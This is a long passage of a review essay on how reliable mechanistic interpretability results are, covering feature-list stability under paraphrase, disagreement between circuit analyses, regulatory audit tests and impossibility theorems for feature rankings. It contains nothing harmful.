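A label describes a neuron or feature across many inputs, but researchers also explain how a model processes a single sentence by listing the features most active on it. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether these lists stay the same when the sentence is paraphrased. Gerasimov and colleagues, among others, found that SAE features vary with the SAE's random seed, but Ladner and Althoff kept both the model and the SAE fixed.

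Ladner and Althoff studied five model families and two kinds of sparse network, the SAE and the transcoder. A transcoder receives the same input as an MLP block and learns to imitate the block's output using a few active features. They took sentences from Wikipedia and chose the word with the most dictionary senses in each as the target. They then changed the text before the target in three ways. The mildest change replaced one word with a synonym from WordNet, an electronic dictionary. The next replaced every content word (nouns, verbs and the like), and the strongest used a language model to rephrase the sentence.

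They compared the 20 most active features at the target word before and after the change. This table gives the Jaccard overlap, averaged over the model's layers.

| Model | Sparse network | One synonym | All synonyms | Rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | SAE | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | SAE | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
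| Gemma 3 1B | SAE | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Transcoder | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | SAE | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | SAE | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

An overlap of 0.79 means that about 18 of the 20 features stay on the list, and 0.37 means that about 11 do. The paper's most striking figure, a 73 per cent loss of overlap after replacing a single word with a synonym, comes from the worst layer of the GPT-2 SAE, the least stable combination in the table.

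These numbers describe the worst case found in a search, not ordinary paraphrases. For each sentence, Ladner and Althoff recorded the model's activations on all the paraphrases and took the range of each coordinate. These ranges form a box, and the researchers searched it for the point that changed the list most. If the original sentence gives the activations (0, 0) and a paraphrase gives (2, 1), the box also includes (2, 0) and (0, 1), which neither sentence produced. GPT-2's vectors have 768 coordinates, so most of the box may be far from the activations of any real sentence. The overlap for real paraphrases should therefore generally be higher than in the table.

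Some features drop off the list only because they were close to the cut-off at 20. In a TopK SAE, a feature that falls below the SAE's own cut-off is also removed from the computation. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) studies this problem and argues that a feature's usability depends partly on whether it stays active when the input changes but its meaning doesn't. Cut-offs can't be the whole explanation, though, because the least stable SAE in the table, GPT-2's, uses ReLU, not TopK.

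Part of the instability also comes from the model itself. GPT-2 changed its next-token prediction for 21 per cent of the mildest paraphrases. Ladner and Althoff give no such figure for the other four families. Some of the swaps may also change the meaning, since a synonym for one sense of a word can be wrong for another. In their work on text classifiers, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues counted only the sentences where the prediction stayed the same. Doing that here would show how often the features change when the output does not.

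The overlap between unrelated sentences that contain the same target word would also be a useful baseline. If it were 0.3, a paraphrase that scored 0.37 would have lost nearly everything specific to the sentence, even though every figure in the table is far above the near-zero overlap expected between two random sets of 20 features.

### Proving that a feature stays on the list

A search can find a bad case but can't prove that it is the worst. Ladner and Althoff therefore also calculate how many features must stay in the top 20 everywhere in the box. Before the activation function, a feature's score is a weighted sum of the activations, so its lowest and highest possible scores are easy to compute. A feature is certain to stay in the top 20 if fewer than 20 others could reach its lowest score.

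Here is an invented example with K = 2.

| Feature | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 10 |
| B | 5 | 7 |
| C | 4 | 6 |
| D | 1 | 2 |

Nothing else can reach 8, so A is safe. Both A and C can reach 5, so B might lose its place. If s features are safe, the overlap is at least s/(2K − s), which is 1/3 here. The true worst case lies between this guaranteed minimum and the overlap that the search found.

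A stable list of features is no use if the SAE doesn't match the model. An SAE that activated the same 20 features on every input would get a perfect score for stability. Ladner and Althoff therefore also calculate an upper limit on the SAE's error, which is the largest difference in any coordinate between the real activations and the SAE's reconstruction, anywhere in the box. They pass the whole box through the SAE at once, replacing each step with a simpler one whose range includes every possible result. The resulting limit is never too low, but it can be too high. In GPT-2, the limit grew in later layers. The largest error that a search could find also grew, so overestimation alone doesn't explain the increase.

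They then retrained the SAE for GPT-2's layer 6 on 600 sentences, with a penalty on the range of errors across each box. On 200 new sentences, the guaranteed error limit was about 90 per cent lower. The average number of features active on the original sentences fell from 74.4 to 13.9, and the SAE reconstructed those sentences slightly less well.

The lists of features improved much less. Even after retraining, only 2 or 3 of the top 20 were certain to stay, which guarantees an overlap of just 0.05 to 0.08. Ladner and Althoff conclude that the remaining instability probably comes from GPT-2, since the SAE now follows the model more closely. That is plausible, and the 21 per cent of predictions that changed support it.

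But 2 or 3 is a minimum, and the real number could be much higher. The calculation lets every competing feature reach its highest score at the same time, even if no single set of activations would allow that. And because the retrained SAE has an average of only 13.9 active features, its top 20 must often include some inactive ones, whose ranks mean little. For a single synonym substitution, there are few enough paraphrases to run them all through the model and count the features that stay in the top 20.

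## Would two analysts find the same circuit?

Chughtai and colleagues concluded that small networks combine reorderings by multiplying matrices. In 2024, Stander and colleagues studied the same behaviour and reached a contradictory conclusion. Both papers passed peer review. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) reports that a third study later showed that each account was partly correct, and that the two weren't directly comparable because the teams had run their experiments differently.

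Software can now search for circuits automatically, so two analysts could run the same program on the same frozen network. They would still have to choose its settings, and reasonable analysts choose different ones.

### The settings

Take indirect object identification, where the model has to choose "Mary" over "John". A typical program replaces the signal on each connection between components, measures how much the model's preference for "Mary" changes, and keeps the connections with the largest effects. An analyst has to make at least these choices.

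| Choice | Common options |
|---|---|
| Replacement signal | Zero, random noise, an average, or the signal from another prompt |
| Corrupted prompt | The same sentence with the names swapped, or with three unrelated names |
| What to replace | A component's whole output, or single connections |
| Where to replace it | At every token, or only at the tokens the circuit specifies |
| Metric | The difference between the two names' scores, their probabilities, or the distance between whole outputs |
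| Size | How strong an effect must be for a connection to count |

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same ablation method. They then retested published circuits, including the best-known one for indirect object identification in GPT-2, which Wang and colleagues found by hand. Its faithfulness score is

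100 × (circuit's preference for "Mary" over "John") / (full model's preference)

Wang and colleagues had reported a score of 87 per cent. The score rose substantially when Miller and colleagues replaced single connections instead of whole outputs. It fell when they used signals from other prompts instead of averages, and when they ablated at every token. Across combinations of these choices, scores ranged from below zero to above 100 per cent. The version closest to Wang and colleagues' claim, with specific connections at specific tokens, had a median score well above 100 per cent, meaning that the circuit alone favoured "Mary" more strongly than the whole model did.

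Even the order of the arithmetic affects the score. Suppose the model prefers "Mary" by 4 units on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit prefers it by 3 and 1.5. If we average the units first, the circuit scores 2.25/2.5, or 90 per cent. If we average the two percentages (75 and 150), it scores 112.5 per cent. Miller and colleagues found the same effect in the real data, where a few prompts scored tens of thousands of per cent. A score that large can arise when the model barely prefers either name, because the calculation then divides by a number close to zero.

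### When the ablation changes the question

Some of these disagreements arise because the analysts are answering different questions. Miller and colleagues showed this with a tiny transformer whose algorithm was known, because other researchers had compiled it from a written program instead of training it. At each position in a text, the transformer outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". To do this, an attention head needs each character's position, which it receives through a connection from the input.

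The third character has the same position in every text, so replacing the signal on that connection with the signal from another text preserves the information about position and doesn't change the output. An analyst who uses this test leaves the connection out of the circuit. An analyst who replaces the signal with zero destroys the information and has to keep the connection, so the two find different circuits even though both applied their tests correctly.

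An earlier study had used this network to test three automatic search methods, and all three seemed to make mistakes. The methods replaced signals with ones from other texts, but the answer key listed the connections that matter when signals are replaced with zero. Once Miller and colleagues used the same kind of replacement for both, and had every method score individual connections, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

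The same applies to indirect object identification. If analysts ablate with zeros, their circuit should include the components that make the model predict a name as the next word. If they ablate with averages over similar prompts, those components can drop out of the circuit because they do the same thing on every prompt. Analysts can resolve this disagreement by stating which behaviour they want to explain, but that won't help if they already agree on the behaviour and differ only in the prompts they sampled.

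### Drawing the prompts again

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) treat a discovered circuit as an estimate from a sample, like the result of an opinion poll. They measured the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 small on one prompt at a time. A connection's effect typically varied between prompts by about half its average size. With edge attribution patching (EAP), a popular, faster method that estimates the effects from gradients, the variation was often larger than the average effect.

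Averaging over many prompts reduces this noise. If the standard deviation equals the mean, an average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 10 per cent of the mean. That is precise enough to separate an important connection from a trivial one, but not to rank two connections whose effects differ by a few per cent. A network with thousands of connections may have many such pairs near the cut-off.

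Méloux and colleagues then repeated the whole search with different prompts, using GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three tasks.

| What changed | Average Jaccard overlap | Prompts where circuit and model gave different answers |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompts, resampled with replacement | 0.56 | 44% |
| A newly generated set of prompts | 0.79 | 30% |
| The same prompts, reworded | 0.80 | 15% |

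Two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.56 share about 72 per cent of their connections. The rows aren't strictly comparable because the researchers didn't reword the prompts for one of the tasks. The last column is at least as worrying as the overlap, because a circuit that gives a different answer from the model on 44 per cent of prompts is a poor explanation even if every analyst finds it.

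Changing the settings had larger effects. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, two sets of settings gave circuits of 28 and 10 connections for the task of choosing a later year, with only 3 connections in common. Each circuit's answers differed from the model's on about 20 per cent of prompts, so an analyst couldn't use that error rate to choose between them. For indirect object identification, circuits of 6 and 9 connections shared one. But this example mostly shows that the search failed, because every circuit the researchers found for that task in that model gave answers that differed from the model's on at least 69 per cent of prompts.

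Méloux and colleagues recommend resampling the prompts at least 100 times and calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap is above 0.8, though they call that threshold tentative. They also point out that instability doesn't prove several explanations are equally good, because a better method might remove some of the noise. Their experiments covered only EAP and its variants.

### Thousands of analyses of one behaviour

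Mahale varied seven choices at once, instead of one or two, in studying indirect object identification in GPT-2 small with the software library that Miller and colleagues released. The choices were the quantity used to score connections, the replacement signal, the corrupted prompts, the evaluation metric, the size threshold, the prompt wording and the random seed, which determined the sample of prompts. He took every option from a published implementation, so a competent analyst could defend any of them, and he registered his plan publicly before the main run.

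One of the seven scoring options crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the size rule. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might give a regulator. Each statement gave the part of the network where the circuit was concentrated and classed the circuit as sparse, moderate or distributed.

| Main location | Sparse | Moderate | Distributed |
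|---|---|---|---|
| Early layers | 477 | 36 | 3,107 |
| Middle layers | 269 | 283 | 90 |
| Late layers | 2,153 | 657 | 489 |

Two analyses chosen at random gave different statements 73.2 per cent of the time, compared with a maximum possible of 88.9 per cent for nine statements. The median pair of circuits shared only 4 per cent of its connections. The most common statement, "early layers, distributed", came from 41 per cent of the analyses, and "late layers, sparse" came from another 28 per cent. Mahale regards these two statements as directly contradictory.

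The statements "early layers, distributed" and "late layers, sparse" contradict each other less than they seem to. Circuits with 5,000 or more connections always produced the first statement, and they account for 2,692 of its 3,107 cases. The second comes from much smaller circuits. An analyst who keeps the ten strongest connections is describing far less of the network than one who keeps ten thousand. The strongest connections could be in late layers while most of the supporting ones are in early layers.

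Circuit size matters more than any of the seven choices. If all analysts used the same metric, statements would still flip in 59.4 per cent of pairs. Fixing any one of the other choices leaves the rate above 70 per cent, and fixing the random seed barely changes it. But when Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and removed size from the statement, the rate fell to 27.1 per cent. The remaining disagreements are only about whether the circuit is mainly in early, middle or late layers.

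The 27 per cent rate includes circuits with 5,000 or more connections, which never disagree and supply about 40 per cent of the equal-size pairs. Without them, the rate is about 45 per cent.

Discovered circuits were more stable overall than random circuits of the same size (27 per cent against 42), but only because of circuits with up to 200 connections. Between 500 and 2,000 connections, discovered circuits were less stable than random ones, whose descriptions rarely change at that size.

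### How much weight can the 73 per cent bear?

The size rule discarded 52 per cent of the analyses, and it discarded far more with some metrics than with others.

| Metric | Share discarded |
|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness (how much removing the circuit hurts) | 0.3% |
| KL divergence (distance from the model's output) | 63.0% |
| Difference between the two names' scores | 67.9% |
| Sufficiency (how well the circuit works alone) | 77.9% |

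As a result, 52 per cent of the surviving analyses used comprehensiveness, instead of the planned 25 per cent. This particularly affects the 59.4 per cent figure, which is calculated from pairs of analyses that used the same metric. More than three quarters of those pairs used comprehensiveness, so the figure is weak evidence of how often two analysts would agree if both used sufficiency. In most cases, those analysts would both have found no acceptable circuit, and the flip rate excludes this kind of agreement.

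Many of the surviving circuits are also poor candidates for an explanation. A third of them have only ten connections. Accuracy rose with circuit size, from 51 to 95 per cent. If a circuit counts as correct whenever it scores the right name above the wrong one, 51 per cent is about what guessing would achieve. A competent analyst wouldn't report a circuit that performs at chance. Mahale argues that his flip rate is a lower bound because the library lacks some defensible methods, but excluding circuits that can't do the task might lower it.

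Mahale also designed the program that writes the statements, which gave him a lot of influence over the result. He limited this by fixing the program in advance and testing other versions. The simplest version, written for a person affected by a decision, can produce only two statements, and its statement still flipped in 39.5 per cent of pairs, out of a possible maximum of about 50. But all the versions describe where a circuit is, how big it is or which part of the prompt it uses, and none describes what it does. When Tigges and colleagues followed Pythia models through training, the same three steps still described how the models did this task after the heads carrying them out had changed. Statements about function might therefore flip less often than statements about location.

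The study has one author and covers one task in one small model. Mahale has registered a plan to repeat it on Pythia-160M but hasn't done so. He gives good evidence that an analyst can get very different statements from this library by choosing different defensible settings. The figure of 73.2 per cent depends heavily on the range of sizes he allowed and shouldn't be applied to circuits in general.

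### Could a company file a circuit as evidence?

Mahale chose statements of this kind because of the European Union's AI Act. The Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to prepare technical documentation that covers the system's "general logic" and assesses the technical measures that help people interpret its outputs. It also gives people affected by certain automated decisions a right to a clear explanation of the system's role. These provisions don't mention circuits, and a provider could try to meet them in other ways. Mahale asks whether a second auditor with the same system and tools would confirm a circuit-based explanation if a provider did file one.

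He proposes a simple test. The provider lists all the defensible ways to run the analysis, with a citation for each option, and runs them all. If π* is the share of analyses that give the commonest statement, the provider may file that statement at tolerance α when

π* ≥ 1 − α

With α = 0.1 and 1,000 analyses, at least 900 must agree. In the main experiment π* was 0.41, well short of the 0.80 required at the loosest tolerance he considered. All six versions of the statement failed, but the two-statement version came fairly close at 0.73.

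The test is practical because a regulator doesn't need to decide which settings are correct. But the provider writes the list of options, and a shorter list will usually produce more agreement. The test also lacks a null baseline. A provider who reported only circuits of 10,000 connections could file "early layers, distributed" with perfect agreement. Random circuits of that size also produce perfect agreement on a single statement, so the agreement wouldn't show that the search had found anything. A regulator who adopted the test should require the provider to run it on random circuits too.

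### Different circuits, one computation

Analysts who find different circuits may still have found the same mechanism. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) make the best case for this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They studied a copying task in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The prompt contains five random words, a target word and ten more random words, then repeats the first five, and the model has to produce the target.

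They divided the vocabulary into four bands by how common each word was in the training data, and added a mixed set as a control. For each of the five conditions, they drew three samples of prompts and searched for circuits, which gave 75 circuits. Their search method, ACDC, goes through the connections one at a time and removes those that barely affect the output.

The circuits for rare and common words looked different. Average overlap between two samples from the same band ranged from 0.80 in the smallest model to 0.39 in the largest, and overlap between bands was slightly lower. Circuits for rare words were also larger in four of the five models. An analyst might easily have concluded that the models process the two kinds of words differently.

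Tests of function suggested the opposite. A circuit found with one sample was 99 to 102 per cent as accurate on another sample from the same band as on its own. Adding the connections found for only one band to a shared core raised accuracy on the other bands by 81 to 97 per cent as much as on that band. In the four larger models, the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions alone recovered almost all of the full circuits' accuracy. The researchers also trained small transformers that used different components for two rules, and their method detected the difference, so it can find separate mechanisms when they exist.

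This is strong evidence that low overlap alone doesn't establish a difference in mechanism. It is weaker evidence about analysts who choose different settings, because Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the prompts but kept the search method and each model's threshold fixed. They repeated the analysis with an improved version of EAP, whose circuits overlapped with ACDC's by 0.28 to 0.60. But at the same size, those circuits recovered only 2 to 15 per cent of the accuracy of the four larger models, so the comparison isn't evidence that two working methods find the same mechanism. Copying is also an unusually simple task. Mahale's searches used the EAP family too, which may be another reason so many of his circuits performed poorly.

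Mahale anticipated the objection that his circuits might be interchangeable. He argues that interchangeable circuits should get the same prompts right. Pairs of his circuits agreed on 60 per cent of prompts, which is barely more than chance would produce (Cohen's kappa was 0.015).

The low kappa shows that his circuits aren't interchangeable on individual prompts, but it doesn't show that they carry out different computations. Many of his small circuits performed at about chance, and two such circuits will have a kappa near zero. Among the large, accurate circuits, kappa depends on a few errors. Two circuits could also contain parts of the same mechanism and fail on different prompts because the ablations damaged different parts of it.

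Bayat Makou and colleagues have a similar problem. They offer as a sign of shared function that pairs of circuits in the four larger models agreed on 78 to 93 per cent of prompts. But the circuits in those models averaged 88 to 96 per cent accuracy, and unrelated circuits with those accuracies would agree on 79 to 92 per cent of prompts. Their case therefore has to depend on the transfer tests and the shared core.

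Researchers could test whether the two studies conflict by looking for a shared core among only the accurate circuits in Mahale's collection. If a modest set of connections recovered most of those circuits' accuracy, many of his flips would be differences in description. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the search and keeping only the connections that appear in most runs, which raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points in their experiments.

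### When the comparison creates the result

Analysts can also exaggerate how well circuits agree. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers to predict the next step in short logical proofs. They compared an ordinary network with one in which 75 per cent of the weights were zero. For each network, they listed the ten attention heads that handled the most connections in the circuit. The two lists overlapped by 0.67 on average.

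But many heads had tied scores, and the program broke ties by the order in which the code listed the heads. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.03. Suppose, for example, that the same 40 heads tie for ten places in both networks. The overlap is 1 if the program always takes the first ten on the list, but only about 0.14 if it picks at random, because the two selections then share 2.5 heads on average. The original overlap therefore reflected the order of the heads in the code more than what the networks had learned.

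Much of the apparent agreement between repeated searches on the sparse network could be due to chance. Their groups of connections had an overlap of 0.78 to 0.80, compared with 0.75 to 0.77 for random selections of the same size. Rankings of circuit size were more stable. Sheng and Fu ranked three training conditions by the relative size of their circuits, and two versions of a search gave the same ranking in all six comparisons. Two random rankings of three items match one time in six, so this is unlikely to be luck. Analysts who disagree about what is in a circuit may therefore still agree about which condition produces the largest one.

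The way analysts test a circuit can also hide differences. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, including connections that the search rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared this with keeping only the selected connections. In their largest model, keeping the rejected connections raised the accuracy of the core shared by all conditions by 85 percentage points, which would have made a badly incomplete circuit look nearly perfect.

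*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared two attribution methods on six tasks in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For the same task, the two methods found circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks with an average overlap of only 0.23. The circuits that one of the methods found for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. Changing the method therefore changed the circuit more than changing the task did.

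They also tested whether a task's circuit recurs from one example to the next. They took the highest-scoring 10 per cent of units for each of 1,000 examples and defined the task's circuit as the units that appeared in at least half of these sets. This table gives the results for the improved version of EAP.

| Measurement | Heads and MLP blocks | Individual neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
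| Extra damage from ablating a task's own circuit rather than another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Analysts who work with heads and blocks would therefore agree well from one example to the next, but they would also report much the same circuit for addition as for school science questions. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks, which probably do work that every task needs. Neuron circuits are much more specific to their task, but few of the neurons recur across examples. Sparse autoencoder features behaved much like neurons in the one model where Li and Subramani tried them.

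The figure of 3.9 per cent depends on the cut-off, since a neuron that appears for 45 per cent of examples doesn't count. It also varied by task, with higher figures for simple logic problems and for questions about colours named in the prompt. This variation may help explain why Arora and colleagues, who searched for a separate circuit for each type of sentence, could control verb agreement with so few neurons. Two analysts are probably more likely to find the same neurons for a narrow task like verb agreement than for a broad one, but neither study tested this directly.

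## Can an explanation be faithful, stable and complete at the same time?

Better methods and agreed settings might remove many of the disagreements between analysts, but Caraker and colleagues claim to have found one that nothing can remove. They present a theorem that when a model's inputs are correlated, no ranking of those inputs by importance can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The theorem is about columns of data, and whether it also applies to neurons is a separate question.

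### Three requirements and a short proof

The theorem starts from a score φⱼ(f), the importance of input feature j in the trained model f. It usually comes from SHAP, which uses a formula from game theory to divide each prediction among the inputs. Averaging the size of a feature's share over many predictions gives its overall importance. Write j ≻ k for "the ranking puts j above k". Caraker and colleagues define three requirements:

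- A ranking is faithful to model f if j ≻ k whenever φⱼ(f) > φₖ(f).
- It is stable if it is the same for every trained model.
- It is complete if it decides every pair, with no ties.

They then assume that for any two correlated features j and k, one model ranks j above k and another ranks k above j. This is called the Rashomon property, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

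Take a lender that predicts whether applicants will repay, using their income and their debt-to-income ratio. It trains the same kind of model twice.

| | Importance of income | Importance of debt ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Model 2 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

A complete ranking has to put either income or the debt ratio first, and a stable ranking has to be the same for both models. If income comes first, the ranking is unfaithful to model 2, which relies more on the debt ratio. If the debt ratio comes first, the ranking is unfaithful to model 1, which relies more on income.

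The paper defines faithfulness more strictly than this argument needs. Under its literal definition, a faithful ranking must put income first for model 1 and do the opposite for model 2, so no stable ranking can be faithful to both, even if it allows ties. The paper's slogan, "pick two", therefore doesn't quite hold, because faithfulness and stability still conflict when we give up completeness. We can fix this by calling a ranking faithful if it never reverses the model's order. This definition allows ties, so the conflict then depends on all three requirements.

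Caraker and colleagues describe the proof as deliberately simple, and they concede in an appendix that a fixed ranking's failure to agree with conflicting models is "just the definition of the Rashomon property". The interesting question is how often real models have that property.

### When do equally good models disagree?

The formal property doesn't require accuracy, so one of the two conflicting models could be inaccurate. A symmetry argument shows that two equally accurate models can also conflict. Suppose swapping the income and debt ratio columns would leave the statistics of the data unchanged. Then swapping the two inputs of any model that relies more on income gives an equally accurate model that relies more on the debt ratio. If the training procedure favours neither column, it is equally likely to produce either kind of model.

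This argument never uses the correlation. Two uncorrelated inputs that are equally useful could trade places in the same way. Correlation matters because it lets the order flip even when one input is somewhat more useful. In one simulation, the true effects of two inputs differed by 0.2. Their order never flipped at a correlation of 0.5, but it flipped 48 per cent of the time at 0.9. (A second simulation at 0.9 found no flips for the same difference, and the paper doesn't explain the conflict.)

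In real data, correlated features sometimes swap places in the importance ranking and sometimes don't. In a breast-cancer data set, two measurements of cell nuclei with a correlation of 0.98 swapped in 48 per cent of comparisons between retrained tree-based models. In loan data from Lending Club, none of the three correlated pairs swapped, because one feature in each pair was clearly more important. When the researchers simulated data in which income and the debt ratio had a correlation of 0.99, the two swapped only 8 per cent of the time, although the paper's introduction says each can come first about half the time.

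Caraker and colleagues also surveyed 77 public data sets and found that 68 per cent were unstable, meaning that at least one correlated pair flipped in more than 10 per cent of models. Because one such pair was enough, data sets with more features had more chances to qualify. Of the data sets with fewer than 20 features, 35 per cent were unstable, compared with 93 per cent of the rest.

### Ways out

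One option is to explain a single model and accept that the next one may give a different ranking. The other is to train M models and average their importance scores, which Caraker and colleagues call DASH. Averaging leaves the mean difference D between two features unchanged but divides its standard deviation s by √M, so the probability that the average reverses the true order is

p = Φ(−D√M/s)

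When D/s is 0.5, averaging 25 models cuts this probability from 0.31 to Φ(−2.5), or 0.006. To get it below 5 per cent, M has to be at least 2.71(s/D)², which is 11 models when D/s is 0.5 and 271 when it is 0.1.

The averaged ranking describes an average model, so in this example it would almost always put income first, even though 31 per cent of the individual models put it second. Averaging makes the ranking stable but unfaithful to those models.

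When two features are exactly tied, D is 0 and the formula gives 0.5 for every M. The two averages get closer together as M grows, but each remains equally likely to be ahead. The paper obtains exact ties by assuming that each feature dominates in the same number of models, which is impossible for two features and 25 models. In practice, an analyst needs a rule for declaring ties, such as treating any pair with a test statistic below 1.96 as tied. That rule would wrongly separate about 5 per cent of truly tied pairs.

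Caraker and colleagues write that there is no third option, but their proof doesn't cover methods that report probabilities. A lender could say that income ranked above the debt ratio in 69 per cent of retrained models. That figure becomes more precise as the lender trains more models, and it shows how often the ranking changes between them.

### Does averaging bring flips below 1 per cent?

According to the paper's summary, averaging at least 25 models reduces the flip rate below 1 per cent. But a table near the end lists a maximum flip rate of 48 per cent for each of three software packages after averaging 25 models on the breast-cancer data.

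A nearly tied pair would explain this. A flip rate of 0.48 after averaging corresponds to a D/s of about 0.01 or 0.05, depending on how the table defines the flip rate. With 435 pairs of features, at least one pair that close is quite likely. This is an inference, because the paper doesn't name the pair or discuss the figure. The identical values could also come from how the researchers counted flips. If they compared 25 averages, the smaller side could contain at most 12, and 12/25 is 0.48.

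The paper examines in detail the two measurements with a correlation of 0.98. Their D/s was about 0.15, and their flip rate fell from 44.8 per cent with one model to 29.8 per cent when averaging over 25. The rate reached zero with 50, but that result is uninformative because there were only 50 models in total, so every average of 50 was the same.

The promise comes from a test on synthetic data, and near-ties make it harder to believe. At a correlation of 0.9, single models in that test disagreed in 48 per cent of comparisons. For a typical pair with that rate, the formula predicts that averages of 25 models would still disagree about 18 per cent of the time. Another test on similar data found 3 to 4 per cent. According to the caption of the relevant graph, the quantity falling towards 1 per cent is the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean), so the paper's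 promise may be based on a confusion between two measures. It is safer for anyone using the method to estimate D/s for their own features and calculate M from that.

### Does the theorem reach neurons?

If we identify neurons by their index, the theorem applies, but only because the index is arbitrary. A more interesting version would need a way to recognise the same neuron in two networks, but most of GPT-2's neurons have no close counterpart in a retrained copy, so their rankings can't be compared. It would also need a Rashomon property for neuron roles. For example, a plural-noun neuron might matter more than a negation neuron in one network and less in another that performs equally well. If one were always much more important than the other, their order could be stable.

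The paper's experiments on neural networks don't test this, because they compare rankings of the 30 input columns and don't examine hidden neurons. Caraker and colleagues trained 20 small networks on the breast-cancer data, and 87 per cent of feature pairs had a flip rate above 10 per cent, compared with 37 per cent for tree-based models. SHAP scores for neural networks are approximate, so they also recalculated the scores 20 times for one fixed network. Only 11 per cent of pairs were unstable, so most of the disagreement came from differences between the networks.

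A second experiment used DistilBERT, a small language model, and scored each word by how much attention it received. The researchers added random noise to the attention weights of ten copies of the model, and the order of neighbouring words was unstable in 88 per cent of 59 pairs. When they instead trained the model further on film reviews with five different seeds, the figure was 14.5 per cent. The second figure is the relevant one because the theorem is only interesting for models that work equally well, and the researchers report no accuracy for the noisy copies. They call the result suggestive and say that a theorem about attention would need different axioms.

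In the description of their public code, Caraker and colleagues go further and claim that the impossibility holds "from input features to internal circuits". They report that the importance of components had a correlation of only 0.54 across ten transformers trained on simple children's stories. The paper contains no theorem or experiment on individual neurons or circuits. The correlation suggests that importance varies between runs. But if the components include attention heads, some of that variation could come from comparing heads that aren't counterparts, because heads are numbered as arbitrarily as neurons.

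*Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) avoids the matching problem by comparing circuit sizes. It examined 30 small recurrent networks (which read a sequence one step at a time) that had learned to track, with 100 per cent accuracy, whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. For each network, it used activation patching to find the smallest set of hidden units that carries the answer, and required the output to follow the patch in more than 90 per cent of cases. The smallest set had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

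About half of all pairs of these networks differ in circuit size. The theorem's logic applies here too, since no single statement of the form "this task takes n units" is true of all 30. This is good evidence for something like a Rashomon property inside networks, though only tiny ones. The sizes also depend on the 90 per cent cut-off, so some of the networks may be more alike than their unit counts are.

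### What the computer checked

Caraker and colleagues wrote their proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every logical step. The final version contains 305 theorems and lemmas. An AI coding tool helped write them, but that doesn't make the checked proofs less reliable, because Lean rejects any invalid step, whoever wrote it.

Lean establishes that the conclusions follow from the definitions and assumptions as written. It can't check whether the assumptions are true of real models, or whether a definition captures what people mean by "faithful". The central theorem assumes the Rashomon property, so its proof doesn't show that any particular model has it.

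Another of the paper's results shows how much this matters. For a common type of tree-based model, the researchers proved that the dominant feature in a correlated pair is 1/(1 − ρ²) times as important as the other, where ρ is the correlation. At ρ = 0.9, the predicted ratio is 5.3. When they trained such models and counted how often each feature was used, the ratio was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on tree depth. The proof is valid, but its assumptions about how trees divide their splits between features are too crude.

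The checking still exposed two contradictions in the original assumptions, which matters because anything can be proved from contradictory assumptions.

### A limit that needs only one model

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a different limit, which doesn't involve retraining. For moderately rich classes of models, any attribution method that is both complete and linear can fail to do better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline output. It is linear if its scores for the sum of two models equal the sum of its scores for each model. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's gradients along a path from the baseline to the input.

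A model with one input shows why. Let x be an applicant's income on a scale where the baseline is 0 and this applicant is at 1. Compare two models:

f(x) = x and g(x) = 3x − 2x²

Both models give 0 at the baseline and 1 for this applicant, so any complete method gives income a score of 1 in both. But a little more income would raise the first model's output and lower the second's, whose slope at x = 1 is 3 − 4 = −1. For the second model, the positive score would mislead an applicant who read it as advice to earn more. Linearity extends the problem to models with many inputs, roughly because we can build such models by adding simpler ones together.

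SHAP is both complete and linear, so Caraker and colleagues are wrong to describe this theorem as proving that the two properties "cannot coexist". The theorem limits what a user can infer from the scores, but it doesn't imply that every question about a model is unanswerable. In the example, changing the income slightly and running the model again would answer the question.

### Must an explanation of one model hold for others?

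The obvious objection to the theorem of Caraker and colleagues is that explanations shouldn't have to be stable across models. If model 1 relies on income and model 2 on the debt ratio, their explanations should differ. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi likewise define the field as producing explanations of a particular model, and they judge faithfulness by how well an explanation fits that model.

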